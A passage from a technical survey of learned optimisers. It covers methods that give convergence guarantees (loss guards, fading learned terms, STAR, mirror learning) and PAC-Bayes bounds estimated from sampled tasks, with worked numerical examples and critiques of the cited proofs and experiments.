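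*A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl, 2022) uses a simpler test. Its loss guard computes both the learned step and the classical one and takes whichever gives the lower loss. Suppose the four-unit network from earlier starts at 2 on the quadratic with curvature 4, where it diverges when used alone, and the fallback is gradient descent with step size 0.4. The network's step leads to 4.4, where the loss is 38.7, and the gradient step leads to −1.2, where the loss is 2.9, so the guard takes the gradient step. From −1.2, the network's step leads to −0.4 and the gradient step to 0.72, so the guard takes the network's step. After that, the two rules agree and converge.

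The proof is short. On an $L$-smooth loss, gradient descent with step size $s$ reaches a point $z$ with

$$f(z) \le f(x) - s\Big(1-\frac{Ls}{2}\Big)\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 .$$

The guard never chooses a point with a higher loss than $z$, so the same bound applies to the point it chooses. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some $\mu > 0$ everywhere, then $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$ is at least $2\mu$ times the gap between $f(x)$ and the minimum. Each step therefore multiplies the gap by at most $1-2\mu s(1-Ls/2)$. Vítků and colleagues also require $s$ to be below $2\mu$, but this seems to come from a misplaced factor in their proof. Any $s$ between 0 and $2/L$ is enough. For non-convex losses they claim convergence to a local minimum, but the inequality implies only that the gradient tends to zero, which also happens when the iterates approach a saddle point.

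Calculating the exact loss at every step takes too much computation on large datasets, so in the experiments both optimisers take ten steps on the same small batches, and the guard compares their average loss on ten new batches. The ten steps also give the learned optimiser time to recover from an early rise in the loss. Vítků and colleagues meta-trained an LSTM optimiser on a small digit classifier in runs of 100 steps. On that classifier, the unguarded optimiser began to diverge after about 1,000 steps, while the guarded version switched to gradient descent and kept improving. On convolutional networks, the unguarded optimiser diverged almost at once, and the guarded version did about as well as gradient descent alone.

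Heaton and colleagues' earlier safeguard diverged on the convolutional networks. Its theorem covers only convex problems, so the divergence doesn't contradict it. The loss guard's theorem doesn't cover these networks either, so the guard's success on them is an experimental result.

The loss guard also failed once, on a simple set of points in the plane, where it started to diverge after about 20,000 steps. By then the loss was so low that the two candidates differed by less than the noise in a ten-batch average, so the guard often selected the wrong one. Using more steps and batches fixed the problem. The theorem assumes an exact comparison, and an inexact one is most likely to go wrong late in a run, when the learned optimiser is least reliable.

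In many of these tests, Adam eventually overtook the guarded optimiser, because the fallback was gradient descent without momentum. Using Adam as the fallback gave considerably better results on one dataset. However, the guarded optimiser has only the guarantees of its fallback, and Reddi and colleagues showed that Adam can fail to converge even on convex problems.

### Adding a learned term to gradient descent

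Martin and Furieri (2024), in *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees using nonlinear system theory*, need no test during the run. Their update always contains a gradient step, and the learned part adds a vector $v_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\nabla f(x_t) + v_t, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\|v_t\|^2 < \infty .$$

The loss must be $L$-smooth and bounded from below, but it need not be convex. The step size $\eta$ must be below $1/L$. The learned term can point in any direction, including uphill, as long as the sum of its squared lengths over an infinite run is finite.

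Smoothness limits how much damage the learned term can do. Writing $g_t$ for the gradient and using $\eta \le 1/L$, a short calculation gives

$$f(x_{t+1}) \le f(x_t) - \frac{\eta}{2}\|g_t\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|v_t\|^2 .$$

The gradient step lowers the loss by an amount that depends on the gradient, and the learned term can raise it by at most $\|v_t\|^2/(2\eta)$. Adding up all the steps and rearranging,

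$$\sum_t \|g_t\|^2 \le \frac{2}{\eta}\big(f(x_0)-\inf f\big) + \frac{1}{\eta^2}\sum_t\|v_t\|^2 .$$

Both terms on the right are finite. A sum of infinitely many squares can be finite only if the squares tend to zero, so the gradient tends to zero. Martin and Furieri's proof follows the same steps with slightly different constants.

The search over such rules uses one network to set the length of $v_t$ and another to set its direction. The first is a recurrent network whose output fades quickly enough, whatever its weights, that the squared lengths always have a finite sum. The second can use past gradients and losses in any way. Ordinary gradient-based meta-training then works without extra constraints, and the optimiser has the guarantee even if meta-training is stopped early.

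This construction covers every algorithm that converges in the sense that its steps $u_t$ and gradients $g_t$ both have finite sums of squares on every loss in the class. For any such algorithm, let the learned term be $v_t = u_t + \eta g_t$. Its squared lengths also have a finite sum, and adding it to the gradient step $-\eta g_t$ gives $u_t$. For example, if $L = 4$ and $\eta = 0.2$, gradient descent with step size 0.4 corresponds to $v_t = -0.2\,g_t$. Because $v_t$ depends on the loss function, a network that imitates an algorithm on many tasks needs information about each task's gradients. The construction does not cover Lion with a fixed learning rate, because Lion's steps do not shrink to zero.

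The class is so broad that belonging to it guarantees little. An optimiser could stay still for the first million steps, by setting $v_t = \eta g_t$ to cancel the gradient step, and still satisfy the theorem. The limit may be a poor local minimum or a saddle point. The parameters may never converge, because steps of length $1/t$ have a finite sum of squares but an infinite total length. On a loss whose gradient is zero everywhere, such steps could carry the parameters arbitrarily far. The theorem also concerns only the training loss, so it does not rule out a model that fits its training data but does badly on new data.

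Martin and Furieri prove a second theorem for training on small batches, where the loss is a sum of $M$ parts and the optimiser uses the gradient of one part at a time in a fixed order. If the step sizes have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum, as with $1/t$, the gradient of the full loss tends to zero. In this setting, however, the construction may leave out some convergent algorithms.

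They tested this version on a single-layer digit classifier, meta-training on runs of 50 steps. After 20 steps, the classifier's test accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 79.7% for the best hand-designed optimiser and 82.2% for an LSTM optimiser without guarantees. When they replaced the tanh units with ReLU, the accuracies were 86.3%, 61.1% and 88.3% respectively. After 300 steps, the convergent optimiser, the hand-designed ones and the LSTM all had similar accuracy, but the LSTM's steps did not shrink towards zero and the classifier's parameters grew without limit.

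The theorem by itself predicts little about these results. The optimiser did well in the ReLU test even though ReLU units violate the smoothness assumption. It did not transfer to other image datasets with this classifier, but the theorem does not cover that kind of transfer.

### Keeping a rate of convergence

A stronger guarantee also bounds how fast the optimiser converges. In *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025) start from a classical algorithm that converges linearly, meaning that its distance to the solutions after $t$ steps is at most $\gamma^t$ times a polynomial in $t$, for some $\gamma < 1$. They add a learned term that shrinks at the same rate.

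The simplest case is an algorithm that multiplies the distance by at most $\gamma$ at every single step. If $\delta_t$ is the distance after $t$ steps and $\|v_t\| \le c\,\gamma^t$, then $\delta_{t+1} \le \gamma\delta_t + \|v_t\|$, and repeating this gives

$$\delta_t \le \gamma^t\Big(\delta_0 + \frac{c\,t}{\gamma}\Big).$$

The exponential rate is unchanged, but the extra factor matters in practice. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta_0 = c = 1$, the classical algorithm is guaranteed to reduce the distance to about 0.00003 in 100 steps. With the learned term, it takes about 150 steps to guarantee the same distance.

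Martin and colleagues also prove the converse, that every algorithm converging at this rate is a classical algorithm plus a suitable fading term, unless it keeps jumping between different solutions. The classical algorithm must shrink the distance to the nearest solution at every step, and its output must not change too abruptly when its input changes. Gradient descent meets these conditions on strongly convex losses and some non-convex ones. On the non-convex ones, the gradient's component pointing away from the nearest solution must be at least proportional to the distance from that solution. Such a loss has no saddle points or poor local minima, since its gradient can be zero only at a global minimum.

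Nesterov's accelerated method doesn't fully qualify, because its distance to the solution can grow for a while. In such cases, Martin and colleagues add a learned term only once every $N$ steps. Adding it more often weakens the worst-case guarantee. If the classical bound is $10\times0.9^t$, adding the term every 100 steps weakens the guaranteed rate from 0.9 to 0.921, and adding it every 22 steps weakens it to 0.9993, which is almost no progress per step.

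In their main experiment, Martin and colleagues solved linear equations that are very hard for gradient methods because the steepest curvature is about 100 million times the shallowest. The learned term first moved uphill, which built up momentum sooner, and the average run then improved faster than with Nesterov's method alone. A learned optimiser without the fading condition was so unstable in meta-training that they limited its runs to 30 steps instead of 10,000. The resulting optimiser diverged soon after step 30, even on problems from the training distribution. In this case the fading condition made meta-training easier as well as giving a guarantee.

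### STAR and its eigenvalues

The stability condition of Harrison and colleagues, described at the start, can also guide the design of a neural optimiser. Each update adds a step given by a learned matrix to a fixed gradient step of size $\alpha$. If the matrix multiplies the gradient by $p$ along a direction with curvature $a$, the update multiplies the error in that direction by $1-(\alpha+p)a$.

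Suppose $a = 4$ and the learned part points slightly uphill, with $p = -0.1$. Adding the fixed gradient step with $\alpha = 0.2$ changes the factor from 1.4 to 0.6, which turns divergence into convergence. But if the learned part already takes large downhill steps, with $p = 0.4$, the same fixed step changes the factor from −0.6 to −1.4 and causes divergence. Harrison and colleagues therefore combine the fixed step with measures that keep the learned part small.

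Dividing the update by an estimate of the gradient's typical size also helps. In the idealised model, this raises the upper limit on $\alpha + p$ from $2/\lambda_{\max}$ to $2/\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. If $\lambda_{\max} = 100$, for example, the limit rises from 0.02 to 0.2.

The optimiser they built from these ideas, STAR ("stabilized through ample regularization"), is a modified version of the small network with 39 inputs per parameter. Its step is

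$$\beta_1 e^{\beta_2 m_g}\,g + \beta_3 e^{\beta_4 m_b}\,\frac{d}{v} .$$

Here $g$ is a hand-designed step that combines Adam with averaged momentum, $v$ is the running estimate of gradient size, and the four $\beta$s are constants. The network outputs $d$, $m_g$ and $m_b$. The output $m_g$ scales the hand-designed step directly. Without $m_g$, the network would have to cancel unwanted parts of the step with $d$, and any small error in $d$ would leave some of them in place. Strong weight decay on the network's own weights during meta-training discourages large values of $d$. These changes add six weights to the original 197.

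Harrison and colleagues meta-trained STAR on one task, a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, in runs of 2,000 steps, and it stayed stable for almost a hundred times as many. They then applied it to four unfamiliar tasks, including a language model with 175 times as many parameters as the meta-training network, trained for five times as many steps. The original learned optimiser, without STAR's modifications, diverged on all four. With a suitable amount of weight decay, STAR did about as well as tuned Adam and sometimes clearly better, but the right amount differed between tasks, so someone still has to choose it.

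STAR has no convergence guarantee. The eigenvalue conditions apply to a learned matrix on a quadratic with fixed curvature, whereas STAR is a nonlinear network, and weight decay only discourages large outputs. On real networks the curvature changes during training. Harrison and colleagues note that training tends to run very close to the upper stability limit, and that it is unclear how closely neural-network training resembles convex optimisation. There is good evidence that the modifications help, but it comes from the transfer experiments rather than the eigenvalue analysis.

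### Searching within a proven family in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The advantage $A$ of an action measures how much better it is than the policy's average choice. Mirror learning is a family of algorithms that choose the new policy by maximising, in each situation, the average of

$$r A - f(r, A),$$

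where $r$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the average uses the old probabilities. The function $f$ is a penalty for changing the policy, known as the drift. On average it must never be negative, it must be zero when the policy stays the same, and its slope there must also be zero.

These conditions ensure that the new policy is no worse than the old one. Keeping the old policy scores zero, because its average advantage over itself and the penalty are both zero. The new policy has the highest possible score, so it scores at least zero. Its average advantage is therefore at least as large as the penalty, which makes it at least as good as the old policy in every situation.

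The condition on the slope prevents the algorithm from getting stuck. Suppose a situation has two equally likely actions, with advantages 1 and −1. If the first action's probability becomes $p$, the average advantage is $2p-1$. A penalty of $10(p-\tfrac12)^2$ leads to $p = 0.6$, which is an improvement. A penalty of $3|p-\tfrac12|$ rises faster than the advantage, so the policy would stay at one half forever.

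*Discovered Policy Optimisation* searched within this family by representing $f$ as a small neural network whose form enforces the conditions. Its inventors then studied the learned function and replaced it with a formula. For actions with a positive advantage, the formula is

$$f = \max\Big(0,\; z - c\tanh\frac{z}{c}\Big), \qquad z = (r-1)A,$$

with a constant $c$. For negative advantages it has the same form, with $z = A\log r$ and a different constant. Anyone can check the conditions, since $z - c\tanh(z/c)$ is positive for positive $z$ and has value and slope zero at $z = 0$. When a good action becomes more likely, $rA - f$ equals $A + c\tanh(z/c)$. This can never exceed $A + c$, so the reward for increasing the action's probability levels off.

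A search limited to $f$ can't discover an entirely new kind of reinforcement learning, which DiscoRL's broader search might, but the family's theorem applies to both the learned function and the formula. The theorem assumes exact advantages and an exact maximum in every situation. In practice, programs estimate advantages from a limited number of trials and take a few gradient steps on a neural network instead of finding the exact maximum, so the policy can still get worse from one update to the next.

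### What the guarantees cost and where they apply

The table compares the designs. The last column lists what users give up.

| Design | Proven result | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard with reference value | Distance to solutions tends to zero | Convex problem | An extra gradient for each proposal |
| Loss guard | Converges to the minimum | Smooth, strongly convex loss; exact comparison | Two optimisers running side by side |
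| Gradient descent plus fading term | Gradient tends to zero | Smooth loss, known limit on curvature | Learned steps must fade |
| Linearly convergent version | Keeps a rate of convergence | Classical algorithm already has that rate | Learned steps must fade exponentially |
| STAR | None for the full optimiser | Quadratic loss in the analysis | Weight decay needs tuning |
| Mirror learning | Policy never gets worse | Exact advantages and maximisation | Search limited to the penalty |

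The loss guard adds a lot of computation and memory use for large models. A gradient takes roughly as much computation as three evaluations of the loss. The two optimisers need separate gradients because they are at different points after their first step, and comparing them takes two more loss evaluations per step. Each step therefore takes as much computation as about eight loss evaluations instead of three, and the guard has to keep two copies of the model in memory. The fading designs avoid this overhead, but late in a long run they are practically the same as the classical algorithm they started from. If that algorithm is plain gradient descent, they may do worse than Adam, as the loss guard did.

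The smoothness assumption is a bigger obstacle, because even a two-layer network with one weight per layer can violate it. If the model multiplies its input by the two weights in turn and the loss is $(w_1w_2-1)^2/2$, the curvature in the direction of $w_1$ is $w_2^2$, which has no upper limit, so no finite $L$ exists. Gradient descent with step size 0.1, started with both weights at 10, moves them to −89 and then to about 70,000. A loss guard with this fallback could avoid the jump only if the learned optimiser proposed a better step. The guarantees would apply again if a run stayed within a region of limited curvature and the step size suited that region, but nobody knows this region in advance for a large network.

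These methods also lack tests at scale. Martin and Furieri's classifier had one layer, the largest network in the loss guard's experiments had five convolutional layers, and STAR's language model was a five-layer transformer. Celo2 and µLO have so far been more useful for large models, although they constrain only the size of each step and have no convergence proofs.

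## Guarantees estimated from sampled problems

Guarantees that hold on every problem require restrictions on the update rule and assumptions, such as smoothness, that neural networks often violate. If an optimiser only has to work on most tasks from some distribution, we can run it on a sample of those tasks and calculate a guarantee from the results, even if nobody understands the update rule.

### Testing a finished optimiser

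Suppose we run the optimiser returned by a search on 300 new tasks, drawn independently from the distribution we care about, and none of the runs diverges. If the optimiser diverged on 1% of tasks or more, the chance of 300 clean runs would be at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. "Failure" can mean anything we can check at the end of a run, such as a loss above 0.01. If three of the 300 runs fail, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 2.6%.

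The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the search space, because the 300 tasks weren't used in the search. The earlier capacity bounds needed so many tasks because they had to cover every optimiser the search might return, whereas here we test only one.

The calculation changes if we use the same tasks to choose the optimiser. Suppose that 1,000 candidates each fail on 1% of tasks. On average about 49 of them will have a clean record on 300 tasks, so a clean record no longer shows that a candidate is better than this. With $K$ candidates, the chance that any candidate with a failure rate of at least $p$ gets through $N$ tasks without a failure is at most $K(1-p)^N$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, we need

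$$N \ge \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)} .$$

For $p = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this means 299 tasks for one candidate, 986 for a thousand and 1,673 for a million. The number grows with the logarithm of $K$, so even large searches can be practical. We can avoid this growth by choosing a candidate on one set of tasks and testing it on 299 others, but then the search can't use those 299.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

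The formula above applies the same penalty to every candidate. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply a smaller penalty to optimisers that seemed promising in advance. Before looking at the sample, we fix a prior $P$, a probability distribution that gives more weight to optimisers we expect to do well. Afterwards we choose a second distribution $Q$, the posterior, which can favour the optimisers that did best on the sample. The bound concerns the average performance of optimisers drawn from $Q$, and it includes a penalty for how much $Q$ differs from $P$.

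Sucker, Fadili and Ochs (2024), in *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, restate a well-known version by Catoni. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $N$ independent sample tasks, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}[R(\theta)] \le \mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}[\hat R(\theta)] + \frac1\lambda\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac1\delta\Big) + \frac{\lambda C^2}{8N} .$$

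Here $\theta$ stands for an optimiser's settings, $R(\theta)$ for its expected loss on a new task and $\hat R(\theta)$ for its average loss on the sample. All losses must lie between 0 and $C$, and $\lambda$ is a positive number we fix in advance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the average of $\ln(Q(\theta)/P(\theta))$ under $Q$. It is zero if $Q$ equals $P$ and infinite if $Q$ gives weight to optimisers that $P$ excludes.

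Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 100 optimisers, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and we use 1,000 sample tasks with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 250$. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one optimiser, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, and the terms added to the sample average come to 0.062. If this optimiser failed on 3% of the sample, its true failure rate is at most 9.2% with 95% confidence. If the prior had given it half the total weight, the bound would be 7.6%. Spreading $Q$ evenly over ten optimisers also reduces the penalty, but the bound then applies only to their average failure rate.

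Testing the finished optimiser on separate tasks gives a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes. If it fails on 30 of 1,000 fresh tasks, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 4%. But the PAC-Bayes bound holds for every $Q$ at once, so the same tasks can both select the optimiser and support the guarantee. Its whole right-hand side is also computable, so meta-training can minimise it.

### Trading certainty for speed

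Average loss is an awkward measure of an optimiser's performance, because one diverging run can outweigh thousands of good ones. Sucker and colleagues illustrate this with one-parameter quadratics whose curvature is 1 on 99% of tasks and 100 on the remaining, steeper 1%. A step size of 0.01 solves the steep tasks in one step but takes about 690 steps to shrink the error a thousandfold on the others. A step size of 1 solves the common tasks in one step but multiplies the error on the steep ones by −99 at each step. After ten steps from $x_0 = 1$, the loss on a steep task is about $4\times10^{41}$, which brings the average over all tasks to about $4\times10^{39}$ even though the optimiser is ideal on 99% of them.

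*PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms* (Sucker and Ochs, 2022) treats speed and reliability separately. It bounds the average loss over convergent runs only, and lets the user set a minimum probability of convergence. A run counts as convergent if its final loss is below its starting loss, which is a weak requirement. The 2024 paper lets users set a stricter one, such as a final loss below a chosen threshold.

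Minimising such a bound can still favour an optimiser that is extremely fast on a few tasks and diverges on the rest, because the penalty for a low success rate may be too small. Both papers prevent this through their choice of prior. A posterior can't include optimisers that the prior excludes, since its divergence from the prior would then be infinite. If every optimiser in the prior succeeds on at least 90% of tasks, so does every optimiser in the posterior.

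Sucker and colleagues build such a prior in stages:

- The optimiser first imitates a known method such as gradient descent, so that it doesn't begin with wild steps.
- Gradient-based meta-training then improves it. Once the optimiser meets the minimum success rate, the procedure rejects any change that would take it below that rate.
- Random changes to the result, subject to the same test, produce a finite collection of optimisers, which forms the prior.
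- A separate set of tasks determines the posterior.

The test is the weak point because nobody knows a candidate's true success rate. Sucker and colleagues estimate it by running the candidate on validation tasks until the remaining uncertainty is small enough. In a two-dimensional illustration, this procedure wrongly accepted some candidates close to the limit. Testing many candidates on the same validation tasks also favours those that happen to do well on them, just as choosing among 1,000 candidates did above. The minimum success rate is therefore only an estimate until someone tests the final optimiser on fresh tasks.

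In their 2022 experiments, Sucker and Ochs searched for only two numbers, the step size and momentum of a hand-designed method. The tasks were quadratics with 50 parameters and varying curvatures, and each run lasted 50 steps. They used 100 tasks for the prior, 100 for the posterior and 200 for testing. When they required convergence on 90% of tasks, the learned settings reached a clearly lower loss than the settings with the best worst-case rate. Lowering the requirement to 70%, 50% or 30% brought no further gain, apparently because the procedure made little use of the looser requirement. In further tests on 25 sets of 250 tasks for each requirement, the share of runs that converged was always well above the minimum. Sucker and Ochs suspect that their way of building the prior makes it too conservative.

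In another experiment, the only learned parameter was the step size of gradient descent. As the runs were lengthened from 5 to 135 steps, the posterior concentrated more tightly near $2/(L+\mu)$, the best step size in the worst case, where $L$ and $\mu$ are the largest and smallest curvature. Longer runs had the same effect in the first gradient-descent example. In a long run, the directions in which the error shrinks most slowly contribute most of the final loss, so optimising for the average gives nearly the same answer as optimising for the worst case.

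### From sampled runs to convergence

Convergence in the usual sense is defined over infinitely many steps, so no finite run can show it. In *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize*, Sucker and Ochs (2024) look instead for properties of a run that imply convergence. If 90% of runs have these properties, at least 90% converge.

They take the properties from a 2013 theorem by Attouch and colleagues. There must be positive numbers $a$ and $b$ such that, at every step,

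$$f(x_{t+1}) + a\,\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|^2 \le f(x_t) \quad\text{and}\quad \|\nabla f(x_{t+1})\| \le b\,\|x_{t+1}-x_t\| .$$

The parameters must also stay bounded. Gradient descent with step size 0.4 on the quadratic with curvature 1 satisfies both inequalities, with $a = 2$ and $b = 1.5$.

The first inequality means that a long step must lower the loss by a large amount. The loss can't fall for ever, so the steps must shrink to zero, and the second inequality then forces the gradient to zero as well. If the loss also satisfies a technical condition, the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, the run converges to a single point instead of drifting for ever. This is a critical point, where the gradient is zero, but not necessarily a minimum. Most losses used in practice have the property, including many with kinks, for which a generalised gradient replaces $\nabla f$.

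A falling loss alone doesn't guarantee convergence to a stationary point. On $f(x) = x^2/2$, suppose a run starts at 2 and moves towards zero in steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The loss falls at every step and the first inequality holds with $a = 1$, but the run converges to 1, where the gradient is 1. The second inequality rules this out, because the gradient stays above 1 while the steps shrink to zero.

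The probability that a run has all the properties can now be bounded from a sample. Let $\hat q$ be the share of sample runs that lack at least one of them, averaged over $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every posterior $Q$ the probability of convergence is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{N}\hat q - \frac1N\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac1\delta\big)\Big)}{1-e^{-\lambda/N}} .$$

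If $\hat q = 0$ and $\lambda$ is very large, the fraction is close to $1-\exp(-(\mathrm{KL}+\ln\frac1\delta)/N)$. For a single optimiser and 300 tasks, this gives the 1% limit from the start of the section. For $K$ equally likely candidates, the divergence is $\ln K$, which gives the formula for choosing among $K$ optimisers. But a very large $\lambda$ is risky, because even a few violations then make the bound useless.

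Sucker and Ochs tested the result on two neural optimisers whose updates they did not constrain. The first minimised quadratics with 200 parameters in runs of 500 steps. It was much faster than momentum with the best worst-case settings, and the bound gave a convergence probability of about 75%. A substantially larger share of the runs converged, meaning they reached a loss below $10^{-16}$. Some runs evidently converged without satisfying the first inequality at every step.

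The second optimiser trained a two-layer ReLU network with 351 parameters to fit noisy samples of a polynomial. It lowered the loss faster than Adam with the best of 100 step sizes, and the bound was about 92%. Sucker and Ochs could not check this figure against actual convergence because they didn't know the critical points. They approximated these points by continuing each run with 50,000 tiny gradient steps, and the learned optimiser seemed to be approaching the approximated points.

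Both percentages depend on an assumption about what happens after the last observed step. In a finite run with no steps of length zero, the second inequality always holds for some $b$, and in the experiments $b is chosen after the run. The example that wrongly stops at 1 would therefore pass, since $b = 1{,}025$ is large enough after ten steps. Fixing $b$ in advance would make the check stricter, but it would still cover only the observed steps. Sucker and Ochs acknowledge that a finite run gives only an approximation to their theorem. The experiments show how often the loss keeps falling for the tested number of steps, but they don't establish a 75% or 92% probability of convergence.

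The method is also hard to apply to ordinary neural-network training. Meta-training an optimiser to satisfy the inequalities on most tasks is difficult and slow, and training on small random batches sometimes raises the full loss, which violates the first inequality.

### Bounds on running time

*A Probabilistic Framework for Learnable Optimization Algorithms* (Ochs and Sucker, 2024) extends the approach to any measurable property of a run, provided the property has a finite upper limit. One example is the number of steps a run takes to meet a stopping criterion, with the maximum number of steps allowed recorded for runs that never meet it. Another is the contraction factor, the average factor by which the distance from the optimum (in loss, for instance) shrinks per step. The bound has the same form as Catoni's, with a larger constant in the last term.

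They tried both measures on five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Unknowns | Bound on running time | Bound on contraction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratics | 200 | Fairly accurate | Loose but informative |
| Removing blur and noise from images | 30,000 | Fairly accurate | Useless |
| Sparse regression | 70 | Fairly accurate | Fairly accurate |
| Small ReLU network, all data at each step | 351 | Informative | Informative |
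| The same network, batches of five examples | 351 | Informative | Useless |

On the quadratics, the average running time was under 300 steps out of a maximum of 500, and the average contraction factor was about 0.9. The contraction factor is harder to bound usefully because the bound must be below 1 to show any progress. If the average factor is 0.97, adding a penalty of 0.05 gives a bound of 1.02, which would allow the loss to grow. The same penalty, taken as a share of the 500-step maximum, adds only 25 steps to the bound on running time.

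The average running time was often well above the median because a few difficult tasks took very long. For the small network, a substantial share of tasks did not meet the stopping criterion within the limit. The running-time bound still holds then, but it does not distinguish a run that narrowly misses the criterion from one that diverges. Distinguishing them requires a separate bound on the probability of divergence.

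### Failures that a sample can miss

A guarantee estimated from sampled tasks applies only to the distribution they came from. Suppose an optimiser fails on every language model, and language models make up 0.5% of the distribution. A guarantee that it fails on less than 1% of tasks is then correct, but someone who trains only language models will see it fail every time. The tasks must also be sampled independently, because three hundred variants of one dataset provide little evidence about other datasets.

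Run length matters in the same way. VeLO did badly on the materials task only in its longest runs, so a certificate based on shorter runs could have been valid without predicting the poor results.

Small samples also can't rule out rare failures. An optimiser that fails on one task in 200 still has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million failure-free runs. A sample with no failures can't be used to estimate how bad the missing failures would be. In the example with curvatures 1 and 100, about 5% of 300-task samples contain no steep task. With a step size of 1, every run in such a sample reaches the minimum in a single step, although the error on steep tasks grows 99-fold at each step.

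The PAC-Bayes experiments are also small. The largest problems, the images with 30,000 unknowns, are convex, and the neural networks have only 351 parameters. The simple test on fresh tasks works for models of any size, but it takes hundreds of complete training runs. That is feasible for small image classifiers but would take far too much compute for large language models.
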